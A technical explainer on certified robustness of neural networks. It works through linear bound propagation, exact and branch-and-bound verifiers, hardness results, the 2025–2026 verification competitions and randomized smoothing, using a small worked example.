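In experiments on random networks in the same paper, the set of outputs that the relaxation allowed at small radii was almost the same as the set that the network could produce. At larger radii, the relaxed set was much bigger because more neurons were unstable. The bound is exact when no neuron is unstable, which is one reason training a network for certification can help so much.

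### CROWN and optimized slopes

The free slope α is an obvious place to look for a better bound. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, gave up the parallel lines and chose the lower line for each neuron separately. Their method, CROWN, uses slope 1 if u ≥ |l| and slope 0 otherwise. The area between the ReLU and a lower line of slope α is

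$$\tfrac12\big(\alpha\,l^2+(1-\alpha)\,u^2\big),$$

which is smallest at one end or the other, and the rule picks that end.

CROWN does not help with the example network, because the only unstable neuron there enters with a negative weight and needs the upper line. Changing that weight from −1 to +1 makes the lower line matter. The margin at (0.5, 0.7) is still 1, the exact ℓ∞ distance is still 0.5, and for any slope α the bound is

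$$g\ \ge\ 1-0.2\,\alpha-2\varepsilon.$$

Fast-Lin certifies a radius of 0.461, at which its slope is about 0.39. The second unit's range lies mostly below zero, so CROWN sets the slope to 0 and certifies the full 0.5. With a slope of 1, it would certify only 0.4.

Zhang and colleagues compared CROWN with Fast-Lin on the same networks, images and targets. CROWN's average certified radius was 19% to 21% larger on the four-layer MNIST network and 26% larger on the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network. In ℓ∞, the radius rose from 0.0082 to 0.0100 on MNIST and from 0.0013 to 0.0017 on CIFAR-10. CROWN's upper and lower limits no longer share a matrix when the slopes differ, and the calculation took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long. On the MNIST network, the attack's perturbations were still 13 times as large as the certified radius.

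CROWN also works for networks without ReLUs, since it only needs a line above and a line below each activation function to carry bounds back to the input. Tanh, sigmoid and arctan curve upwards below zero and downwards above it. If a neuron's input range is entirely below zero, the chord between the endpoints is the upper bound and a tangent is the lower bound. If the range is entirely above zero, the tangent is the upper bound and the chord is the lower bound. If the range includes zero, CROWN uses two tangents that each pass through an endpoint. On three-layer MNIST networks, the average ℓ∞ radius was 0.026 with ReLU, 0.021 with sigmoid and 0.012 with tanh. Each figure comes from a different trained network, so we can't tell whether the differences are due to the relaxation or the network.

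Choosing the smallest area is only a rule of thumb, because the lines that fit each neuron most closely don't always give the best final bound. A later method, *α-CROWN*, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent on the bound. In the modified example, the derivative of the bound with respect to α is −0.2, so the ascent lowers α to 0. Every intermediate setting gives a valid certificate, so the user can stop at any time, and a failure to converge can only make the bound looser. For fixed neuron ranges, the best slopes give exactly the value of the linear program, by Wong and Kolter's theorem. α-CROWN also adjusts the slopes used to compute those ranges at the same time.

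### The convex relaxation barrier

By 2019 many methods had appeared that differed in their bounding lines, their slopes or their use of the dual problem. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) puts them into one framework and examines how tight their bounds could get. All of them relax each ReLU separately, as a function of its own input y. The tightest convex relaxation of that kind is the triangle, so a linear program that uses triangles everywhere, including when computing the neuron ranges, gives the best bound these methods can reach.

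Using the dual does not avoid this limit. Salman and colleagues prove that the relaxed problem and its dual have the same optimum. They also show that, for ReLU and other common activation functions, the dual of the original, unrelaxed problem gives the same value as the triangle relaxation.

They then measured how much a tighter relaxation could improve the bounds by solving the full program for networks of various sizes, with ordinary and robust training, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each neuron's range requires its own optimization, so the experiments took more than 22 years of processor time. The best possible relaxation improved only slightly on Wong and Kolter's fast bound, and the upper bounds from projected gradient descent were still 1.5 to 5 times as large as the relaxation's lower bounds. Part of that gap could come from the attack missing smaller adversarial perturbations, but they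 also compared the share of images certified at a fixed radius with an exact verifier's results where it could finish, and again the relaxation did not close much of the gap.

The example network is already at the barrier, so no choice of slopes can raise its certified radius above 0.367. Its first unit is active and needs no relaxation. Its second unit needs an upper bound, and Fast-Lin already uses the triangle's upper edge for this.

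However, the barrier applies only to methods that treat a neuron's output as a function of the single number y. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past it while still handling one neuron at a time, by relaxing the neuron together with the separate values that feed into it. The example shows how this can work. When x₁ is at its lowest value, 0.5 − ε, the difference x₁ − x₂ is at most −0.2, so the second unit must be off. When x₁ is at its highest, the unit's output is at most u. ReLU is convex, so between these two positions the output stays below the straight line that connects them:

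$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)\ \le\ u\,\frac{x_1-(0.5-\varepsilon)}{2\varepsilon}.$$

This line depends only on x₁, so it could not have come from any bound on x₁ − x₂. Replacing Fast-Lin's upper line with it gives a lowest margin of 1 − 2ε, and the certified radius becomes 0.5, which is exact. In the paper's experiments, a fast propagation algorithm based on the paper's tighter relaxation outperformed the best algorithm possible within the barrier.

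Other methods get past the barrier by relaxing several neurons jointly or by using semidefinite programming, which can express products of neuron values. Li and colleagues rank both as tighter than the linear program but list them as practical only up to CIFAR-10. They list interval and linear methods as practical up to Tiny ImageNet, a larger set of photographs in 200 classes.

### What current verifiers still use

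The most successful response to the barrier has been to keep the fast linear bounds and apply them many times. *Branch-and-bound* methods split a problem into one case where an unstable neuron is on and another where it is off. The neuron is linear in each case, so it needs no relaxation. These methods may need thousands of bounds for one image, so speed matters more than a small gain in tightness.

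Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 tools that competed on a common set of verification problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, propagates linear bounds backwards as CROWN does, optimizes the slopes by gradient ascent, and adds branch and bound. The runner-up, vibecheck, also optimizes slopes. Fast-Lin's relaxation is still in use too. Salman and colleagues point out that its parallel lines define the same relaxation as a *zonotope*, a convex set built from a centre and a list of line segments, and PyRAT and CORA, which finished third and sixth, rely on zonotopes.

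SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and gives up if all three are inconclusive. It came ninth without any branching, ahead of four other tools. Agate, which uses plain intervals and splits the input region, came last, though its developer blames this partly on a bug that invalidated its counterexamples. No team describes bounding the gradient the way Fast-Lip does.

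## Exact verification and its computational cost

A linear relaxation is loose because it has to cover both states of every unstable neuron. Exact methods avoid this by treating the two states as separate cases, as we did by hand for the small example network. With k unstable neurons there can be up to 2^k cases (over a billion for k = 30), so a practical method has to rule out most of them in groups. Given enough time, a *complete verifier* either proves that the predicted class is constant on the ball or finds a counterexample. Fast-Lin is incomplete because it may do neither.

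Each run of a complete verifier checks whether the classifier is robust at one radius. Binary search finds the exact distance to the nearest input that the network classifies differently by running the verifier repeatedly, each time halving the interval between the largest radius proved robust and the smallest radius refuted.

### Reluplex: splitting a neuron only when necessary

In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex, which extends the simplex algorithm for linear programs to handle ReLUs. Reluplex gives every neuron two variables, an input y and an output h. The network's weighted sums, the limits of the ball and the condition for a wrong answer become linear constraints. The simplex algorithm searches for values that satisfy these constraints while ignoring the rule h = ReLU(y). If a neuron's values violate the rule, Reluplex changes one of them to repair it, then restores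 the linear constraints, which may cause violations at other neurons. If the same neuron's values keep violating the rule, Reluplex splits the problem into one case with y ≥ 0 and h = y, and another with y ≤ 0 and h = 0.

Take the example network at (0.5, 0.7) and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.45, which is beyond Fast-Lin's 0.367. We look for an input whose margin is zero or less. The first unit is always on and outputs x₁ + x₂. The second unit's input is x₁ − x₂, and its output h is at most 0.7. The point (0.3, 0.6) with h = 0.7 satisfies all the linear constraints, since 0.9 − 0.7 − 0.2 = 0. It breaks the ReLU rule, though, because the second unit's input is −0.3 and its output should be zero. Splitting that unit settles the matter:

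- Off: h = 0, so a wrong answer needs x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.2. In this ball x₁ is at least 0.05 and x₂ at least 0.25, so the sum is at least 0.3.
- On: h = x₁ − x₂, so a wrong answer needs 2x₂ ≤ 0.2, but x₂ is at least 0.25.

Neither case contains a counterexample, which proves robustness at radius 0.45. For a general radius ε, the first case contains no counterexample as long as 1.2 − 2ε > 0.2, and the second as long as 0.7 − ε > 0.1. The first condition fails at ε = 0.5, where the point (0, 0.2) lies on the decision boundary, so one split is enough to find the exact distance to the boundary.

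Reluplex is well suited to the ℓ∞ ball because the ball's constraints are linear. Weng and colleagues note that it can handle ℓ1 with an extension but does not generalize easily to other norms. They also report that a single check on a network with 300 hidden neurons could take a few hours.

### One binary variable per unstable neuron

Mixed-integer programming expresses the same choice as a number. For an unstable neuron with input range [l, u], let a be 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off, and require

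$$h\ge 0,\qquad h\ge y,\qquad h\le u\,a,\qquad h\le y-l\,(1-a).$$

The second and fourth constraints force h = y when a = 1, and the first and third force h = 0 when a = 0. The lowest margin subject to these constraints is therefore the network's true lowest margin on the ball. Stable neurons need no binary variable, so tighter input ranges make the program smaller.

Solvers for such programs first let a take any value between 0 and 1. Eliminating a from the last two constraints then gives h ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l), the upper edge of Wong and Kolter's triangle, so the exact method starts with the same linear relaxation. On the example at radius 0.45, this relaxed program has its minimum at (0.05, 0.25), where the margin is −0.25 and a = 0.5 for the second unit. The solver then tries a = 0 and a = 1 separately and finds lowest margins of 0.1 and 0.3, both positive.

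Exact verification can take a long time because each binary variable can double the number of linear programs to solve, and even one linear program is slow to solve for a large network.

### Branch and bound with fast linear bounds

*Branch and bound* is the general form of this search, and current verifiers mostly replace the linear programs with bounds of the CROWN type:

1. Search for a counterexample with an attack, and stop if it succeeds.
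2. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole ball, and stop if it is positive.
3. Otherwise choose an unstable neuron and split the problem into an "on" branch and an "off" branch.
4. Bound the margin in each branch, discard the branches with positive bounds, and split the others again.

When no branches remain, the verifier has proved robustness. If every neuron in a branch is fixed, the network is linear there, and a linear program determines whether that branch contains a counterexample. The method is therefore complete for ReLU networks even though each bound is loose. A graphics card can bound many branches at once.

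In the example, one split gives bounds of 1 − 2ε for the off branch and 1.2 − 2ε for the on branch. In ℓ2, the corresponding bounds are 1 − √2 ε and 1.2 − 2ε. The smaller of the two resulting radii is 0.6, which is also the exact distance.

These bounds cover the whole ball in each branch, although an on branch contains only the inputs that switch the neuron on. Here the simplification did no harm, but it often does. Take the variant of the network in which the second unit has weight +1. In its on branch the margin is 2x₁ − 0.2, which over the whole ball can fall to 0.8 − 2ε, so the bound would stop at a radius of 0.4. But every input in that branch satisfies x₁ ≥ x₂. *β-CROWN*, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses such constraints by attaching a multiplier β ≥ 0 to each one. Subtracting β(x₁ − x₂) from the margin can only lower it inside the branch, so the result is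 still a valid bound. Its minimum over the ball, for β between 0 and 2, is

$$0.8+0.2\,\beta-2\varepsilon.$$

Setting β = 2 gives 1.2 − 2ε, the true minimum for the branch. The off branch then determines the certified radius, which again equals the exact value of 0.5. In a real network, β-CROWN adjusts all the multipliers by gradient ascent, together with the slopes that α-CROWN already optimizes.

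*Cutting planes are* extra inequalities that the real network satisfies but some solutions of the relaxation violate. One such inequality is the bound on the second unit that depends only on x₁, from the work on the convex relaxation barrier. It made the original example exact without any split. Other cuts come from the search itself. If a verifier has proved that no counterexample has neuron A on and neuron B off, any remaining counterexample must satisfy $a_A\le a_B$. This inequality also helps in other branches, because it excludes relaxed solutions in which A is mostly on and B mostly off. NeuralSAT, another verifier, learns similar rules the way solvers for logical formulas do.

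In 2025, the developers of α,β-CROWN added Clip-and-Verify, which removes the parts of a branch that cannot contain a counterexample and tightens the neuron ranges. At radius 0.45, the on branch of the example needs x₁ ≥ x₂, so x₁ must be at least 0.25 and x₂ at most 0.95. The developers report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) that Clip-and-Verify reduced problem size and running time by over 50% when they verified the stability of neural controllers.

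The next table compares the methods on the original example. Its third column gives each method's lower bound on the margin at radius 0.45, where the true minimum margin is 0.1.

| Method | Certified ℓ∞ radius | Bound at radius 0.45 | Source of the looseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 0.25 | −0.80 | Both units change at the maximum rate |
| Intervals | 0.30 | −0.60 | Units reach their extremes independently |
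| Fast-Lip | 0.333 | −0.35 | Gradient components reach their extremes independently |
| Fast-Lin, CROWN, triangle program | 0.367 | −0.25 | The second unit can be partly on |
| Any of these exact methods | 0.50 | 0.10 | None |

The amount of work depends on the radius. Below 0.367, a single linear bound is enough to certify robustness. Above 0.5, a counterexample exists and an attack can find it. The verifier has to split the problem into branches only when the radius is between these values, and in a large network the number of branches can become enormous.

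### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. Because verification is NP-complete, a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such method exists (the conjecture P ≠ NP).

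A benchmark from the 2026 verification competition shows why verification is so hard. Its problems are instances of 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem, encoded as network verification problems. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy all of them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃) outputs 1 if the values violate this clause and 0 if they satisfy it. If the network's first output is 1 minus the sum of all the clause units, it equals 1 only when every clause holds.

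The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so the network has to detect non-binary inputs. The expression xᵢ − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1) is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between, and a second output can sum it over all inputs. The formula has a solution exactly when some input in the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around (0.5, …, 0.5) makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. A fast complete verifier could therefore be used to solve 3-SAT quickly.

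A counterexample to robustness is short, and anyone can check it by running the network on it. No comparably short proof of robustness is known for networks in general, and a branch-and-bound proof can be as long as the search that produced it.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case. Ladner and colleagues report that four tools solved all 100 verification problems that encoded 3-SAT instances, which had up to 100 variables and an average time limit of about 100 seconds.

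### Approximating the distance is hard too

Weng and colleagues proved that, in ℓ1, it is hard even to certify a radius that is always within a certain factor of the true distance. Let r₀ be the true distance and r ≤ r₀ a certified radius. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a ratio r₀/r of at most (1 − o(1)) ln n on every ReLU network with n neurons, where o(1) is a term that vanishes as n grows. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.2.

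The proof starts from *set cover*. Given d sets that together contain n elements, we want the smallest number of those sets that covers every element. Complexity theorists had already shown that approximating this number within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n is NP-hard.

The network has one input $u_j$ per set. All inputs start at 0, and raising $u_j$ to 1 represents choosing set $j$ and adds 1 to the ℓ1 distance. For each element, one hidden unit detects whether a chosen set contains that element, and the output becomes positive only when all elements are covered. If inputs could only be 0 or 1, the smallest ℓ1 change that makes the output positive would equal the size of the smallest cover.

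Real-valued inputs allow a kind of cheating. With three elements and the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, a cover needs two sets. Setting all three inputs to one half gives every element a total of 1, at a cost of only 1.5. Weng and colleagues prevent this by first passing each input through

$$t_j=-\max(0,\ \delta-u_j)+\max(0,\ u_j-1+\delta),\qquad \delta=\tfrac1d.$$

The value $t_j$ is positive only when $u_j$ exceeds 1 − 1/d, so a half-chosen set contributes nothing. For each element, the network computes the largest $t_j$ among the sets that contain it, and it outputs the smallest of these values. Any change that makes the output positive must therefore change $u_j$ by at least 1 − 1/d for every set in some cover. The ℓ1 distance is thus almost exactly the size of the smallest cover, and a good approximation of either would also approximate the other well.

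The precise constant calls for some caution because the proof uses n for the number of elements, while the network also has units for the sets and needs more ReLUs to compute the maxima and minima. If n counted all of these units, the barrier would still grow like ln n, but possibly with a smaller constant factor. The theorem also covers only ℓ1 and only networks built to be difficult, so it does not rule out a method that works well on the networks people train in practice.

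### What the refuted hypothesis changes

Weng and colleagues also showed that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, achieving the same approximation takes more than $2^{o(n^c)}$ time for some fixed c between 0 and 1. The hypothesis is that, for some δ > 0, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT problem with n variables in time proportional to 2^(δn).

The hypothesis was still open when Weng and colleagues wrote in 2018, but AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that simpler proofs by other researchers followed within days. Anthropic published its version as *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

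The premise of the running-time corollary therefore no longer holds. The corollary's conclusion may still be true, but proving it requires another argument. The approximation theorem is unaffected because it depends only on P ≠ NP, which remains open. The proof of NP-completeness relies on neither assumption.

The refutation also does not supply a fast verifier. "Subexponential" describes only how running time grows, and a subexponential running time can still be impractical at any realistic size. For example, 2^(n/log₂ n) exceeds 10^226 at n = 10,000. Translating a verification problem into 3-SAT would also require variables for the arithmetic on every weight, and these would far outnumber the network's unstable neurons, which branch and bound works on directly.

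### The 2026 competition

The best evidence on what verifiers can do comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition. Each problem consists of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, with no bonus for speed. It earns nothing if it runs out of time and loses 150 points for an incorrect result. If two tools give conflicting results, the one that reports a counterexample has to produce it. The organizers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost.

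Problems are grouped into benchmarks, and the time limits within each benchmark are supposed to total no more than six hours. The tool with the most points on a benchmark scores 100, and the others score in proportion to their points. The regular track, made up of benchmarks that at least half the participants voted for, had 16 benchmarks in 2025 and 24 in 2026. The maximum total score therefore rose from 1,600 to 2,400, so only percentages of the maximum are comparable between the two years.

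| Tool | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 (98%) | 2,344.0 (98%) |
| Vibecheck | – | 2,278.6 (95%) |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 (77%) | 1,813.6 (76%) |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 (89%) | 1,725.5 (72%) |
| NNV | 796.4 (50%) | 1,149.5 (48%) |
| CORA | 987.2 (62%) | 1,055.5 (44%) |
| nnenum | 740.3 (46%) | 489.3 (20%) |
| SobolBox | 593.3 (37%) | 450.8 (19%) |

The 2025 figures use the stricter of two rules that Kaulen and colleagues applied to counterexamples. Under the more lenient rule, α,β-CROWN scored the full 1,600 points. Low totals are partly due to several tools entering only about half of the benchmarks. NeuralSAT fell from second to fourth place partly because the newcomer Vibecheck overtook it. NeuralSAT also lost about 140 points to penalties for incorrect results, and without those penalties it would have stayed ahead of PyRAT.

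α,β-CROWN, the winner, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the regular track, or 94%. Its score was higher, at 98%, because the best tool on a benchmark gets 100 even if it leaves many problems unsolved. Vibecheck solved 3,108 problems, or 92%. Most of the points that α,β-CROWN missed were on a benchmark of vision transformers.

Vibecheck is the more surprising entry because Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months, using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and it performs close to the state of the art. It combines known techniques, including zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and optimized slopes, with its own branch-and-bound solver for graphics cards. Stony Brook's older tool, nnenum, which runs without a graphics card, came eleventh. Bak helps organize the competition, but the scoring is automatic and the results are public.

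Progress since Reluplex is easiest to see on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. When Katz and colleagues first tested Reluplex on these networks, verification took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 problems. α,β-CROWN completed many of the proofs in about two seconds each.

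### What separates solved from unsolved problems

The entry SuperSimple uses an attack, CROWN and α-CROWN but never splits, so comparing it with α,β-CROWN suggests how much the search contributes. The comparison is imperfect because SuperSimple ran without a graphics card. The next table shows how many proofs each tool found.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Solved by the best tool | Proofs by α,β-CROWN | Proofs by SuperSimple |
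|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 100% | 139 | 54 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 100% | 418 | 161 |
| Malware classification | 102,000–1.5 million | 100% | 121 | 120 |
| ReluSplitter | 13,000–625,000 | 100% | 96 | 28 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 80% | 127 | 0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 89% | 139 | 0 |
| VGG-16 (ImageNet) | 138 million | 100% | 18 | 0 |
| Certified training | – | 63% | 27 | 0 |

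Network size explains little of the difficulty of verification. The largest network, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Some of these properties let only a single pixel change, which leaves most neurons stable. Another benchmark has networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and several tools solved all of it. When there are few inputs, a verifier can divide the input region into small pieces instead of splitting neurons.

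ReluSplitter is the most direct evidence that unstable neurons are what makes a problem hard. It rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more of them. In our example the first unit always passes on its input s = x₁ + x₂. Replacing it by

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1.2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(1.2-s)+1.2$$

changes nothing in the output within the ball but adds two unstable neurons. The true distance is the same, while a verifier that relaxes each neuron separately now has more places to lose precision. The two leading tools still solved all 120 problems. SuperSimple found fewer than a third of the proofs.

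The difficulty of verification depends as much on the radius as on the network. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet benchmarks and had removed the images that plain CROWN could verify, which partly explains SuperSimple's zeros. The remaining images are mostly difficult cases, where the tested radius lies between the radius CROWN can prove and the true distance to the nearest adversarial example.

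Kaulen chose the 60 problems in the certified-training benchmark by how long α,β-CROWN had taken on them, and included 18 that it had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds. In the competition, with an average time limit of six minutes, α,β-CROWN solved 38 (63%). The networks were trained to be verifiable, so the 22 failures are not due to training that ignored verifiability. Because the problems were deliberately chosen to be hard, 63% is not an estimate of the success rate on ordinary images.

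Counterexamples are much easier to find than proofs. Over the whole regular track, SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples compared with α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but only 544 proofs compared with 1,982. On a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers whose units output only +1 or −1, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 problems. No tool found any proofs, and the other nine problems are undecided. Straight lines fit these units poorly because their output jumps between two values instead of bending like a ReLU's.

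## Certificates for a classifier averaged over random noise

Linear relaxations and complete verifiers analyze a network neuron by neuron, so they lose precision or slow down as networks grow. Randomized smoothing uses only the network's outputs. It builds a new classifier that runs the original on many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common answer, then certifies a radius for this new classifier.

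### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Let f be any classifier, called the base classifier. Let η be Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ to every input value. The *smoothed classifier* returns the class that f predicts most often under this noise:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big).$$

A small shift of x barely changes the distribution of the noisy copies, so it barely changes these probabilities, however erratic f is.

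Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, used this fact to build PixelDP, the first certified defence that worked on ImageNet. Their proof comes from differential privacy, a theory that limits how much the result of a randomized computation can depend on any one record in a database. PixelDP treats the image as the database and its pixels as the records. Suppose the noise guarantees that no perturbation within the radius changes a class's expected score by more than a factor $e^a$ plus a constant b. If $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the expected scores of the top class and the runner-up, the answer cannot change as long as

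$$s_A > e^{2a}\,s_B+(1+e^a)\,b.$$

The factor $e^a$ enters twice because the top score may fall while the runner-up's score rises.

This bound is valid but loose. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the best possible one for Gaussian noise. If the top class has probability at least $p_A$ and every other class at most $p_B$, the answer of g is constant within an ℓ2 distance of

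$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With two classes, $p_B = 1-p_A$ and the radius is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. For σ = 0.5 and $p_A$ = 0.9, this is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. From the same figures, PixelDP's condition with the standard noise formula of differential privacy certifies only about 0.20.

The proof for two classes looks for the worst base classifier. Fix a perturbation δ. All we know about f is that it assigns class A to at least a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies of x. Among all classifiers with this property, which one assigns A to the fewest noisy copies of x + δ? It should give A to the points that are common around x but rare around x + δ. The ratio of the two Gaussian densities depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, so the worst classifier is a half-space with its boundary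 perpendicular to δ. For this half-space to contain a share $p_A$ of the copies of x, its boundary must be $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ away from x. After the shift, the probability of A is

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big),$$

which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2$ is less than R. The half-space is itself a possible base classifier, so nobody can derive a larger radius from $p_A$ alone.

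The theorem can also be read as a Lipschitz guarantee. For each class, Φ⁻¹ of its probability changes at a rate of at most 1/σ, so the difference between two classes' values changes at a rate of at most 2/σ. Dividing this difference by 2/σ gives R. For a two-class linear classifier, smoothing doesn't change the predictions, and R is the exact distance to the boundary.

On the small example network at (0.5, 0.7), noise with σ = 0.5 leaves the answer unchanged in about 85% of draws, which certifies an ℓ2 radius of 0.52. That radius applies to the smoothed classifier, whose boundary is about 0.53 away, while the network's own boundary is 0.60 away. The network's margin is positive on a wedge, and at a point on the wedge's edge less than half of the noise falls inside it, so smoothing moves the boundary inwards in this example. In general, the certificate gives no guarantee for f, which may have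 adversarial examples very close to x.

### Estimating the probabilities from samples

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their procedure runs f on 100 noisy copies of the input and takes the most frequent class as its guess. It then runs f on 100,000 fresh copies, counts how many receive that class, and computes a lower confidence bound on $p_A$ that is wrong with probability at most α = 0.001. If the bound is above one half, the procedure substitutes it for $p_A$ in $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ and reports the resulting radius. Otherwise it abstains. To certify a radius of 0.64 at σ = 0.5, about 90,300 of the 100,000 copies must receive the guessed class.

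The number of samples also limits the certified radius. Even if all n samples agree, the best bound is $p_A\ge\alpha^{1/n}$. For α = 0.001, this gives a radius of at most 1.5σ with 100 samples, 3.2σ with 10,000 and 3.8σ with 100,000. A radius of 5σ would require about 24 million samples that all agree.

For each input, the reported radius thus has at most a 0.1% chance of being false. Over the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, that allows up to ten false certificates on average. This chance comes from the random draw of noise, so an attacker who chooses the input before the draw cannot raise it above 0.1%.

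A user can only estimate the smoothed classifier's answer. Cohen and colleagues do this with a faster procedure that abstains when the vote is too close. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this by moving the input almost to the certified radius, where the top class may have a probability barely above one half. The certificate guarantees that g's answer stays the same there, but the sampling procedure may still abstain.

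Certification is also slow, taking 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet with one graphics card in 2019. A prediction from 100 samples on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds.

### From noisy training to diffusion models

The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. At σ = 0.5, the noise on an ImageNet image with 150,528 input values has an ℓ2 norm of about 194, roughly 300 times the radius of 0.64. An ordinary classifier is not trained on such noisy images, so smoothing it would give poor results. Lecuyer's and Cohen's groups therefore trained their base classifiers on noisy images.

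Cohen and colleagues tested a smoothed ResNet-50 on 500 ImageNet images, using 100,000 noise samples to certify each one. At σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier classified 67% of the unperturbed images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. PixelDP had reached 16% at that radius. At the time, no other certified defence worked on full-size ImageNet images.

Because the theorem assumes nothing about f, the base classifier can also be a chain of two models, the first to remove the noise and the second to classify the result. Salman and others introduced this *denoised smoothing* in 2020, with denoisers they trained for the purpose, and certified 33% on ImageNet at radius 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the denoiser with a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise.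 Such a model trains on images of the form

$$\sqrt{\gamma_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\gamma_t}\,\cdot\text{noise},$$

where the step t determines how noisy the image is. To match a noise level σ, their method picks the step at which $(1-\gamma_t)/\gamma_t=\sigma^2$, multiplies the noisy image by $\sqrt{\gamma_t}$, has the model estimate the clean image once, and classifies the estimate. On ImageNet they combined two existing models, a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million, and trained neither further.

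The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet. Cohen's group used 100,000 samples per image and Carlini's group used 10,000, and both usually set α = 0.001. The third column gives the best earlier result that Carlini's group lists, at whichever noise level (0.25, 0.5 or 1.0) worked best for the method.

| ℓ2 radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Best result before diffusion | Carlini and colleagues, 2022 |
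|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% (σ = 0.25) | 57.0% | 71.1% (σ = 0.25) |
| 1.0 | 37% (σ = 0.5) | 44.6% | 54.3% (σ = 0.5) |
| 1.5 | 29% (σ = 0.5) | 39.8% | 38.1% (σ = 0.5) |
| 2.0 | 19% (σ = 1.0) | 30.4% | 29.5% (σ = 1.0) |
| 3.0 | 12% (σ = 1.0) | 23.4% | 13.1% (σ = 1.0) |

Cohen and colleagues list σ = 0.5 for radius 2.0, but 100,000 samples cannot certify a radius above 1.9 at that noise level. Carlini and colleagues list 44% accuracy on unperturbed images for this entry, which fits σ = 1.0.

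Diffusion helps most at small radii. Carlini and colleagues write that they beat every earlier method up to radius 2, but their table shows an ensemble method slightly ahead at 1.5 and 2.0. They suspect that under heavy noise the diffusion model adds content that changes the image's class. Using fewer samples probably also weakens the results at large radii. A radius of 1.5 at σ = 0.5 is three standard deviations, so at most 3 of the 10,000 noisy copies may receive a different class, whereas about 100 could with 100,000 samples.

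Two experiments explain why the method works. Running the diffusion model's full sequence of steps gave sharper images than a single estimate, but the added detail was often wrong, and the classifier labeled fewer of the images correctly. A later sampler that adds no fresh noise between steps did better than the single estimate but needed 35 evaluations per image. Training the denoiser on many noise levels also improved accuracy. On CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.5, classifier accuracy was 60.1% after a denoiser trained only for that level and 72.3% after a standard diffusion model.

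Carlini and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier on denoised images and, with σ = 0.25 and 100,000 samples, certified 79.3% of the full CIFAR-10 test set at radius 0.25 and 65.5% at radius 0.5. That classifier had also been trained on a much larger collection of photographs. A smaller classifier trained only on CIFAR-10 reached 76.7% and 63.8% after the same fine-tuning, so the extra data explains little of the improvement.

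### Work in 2025 and 2026

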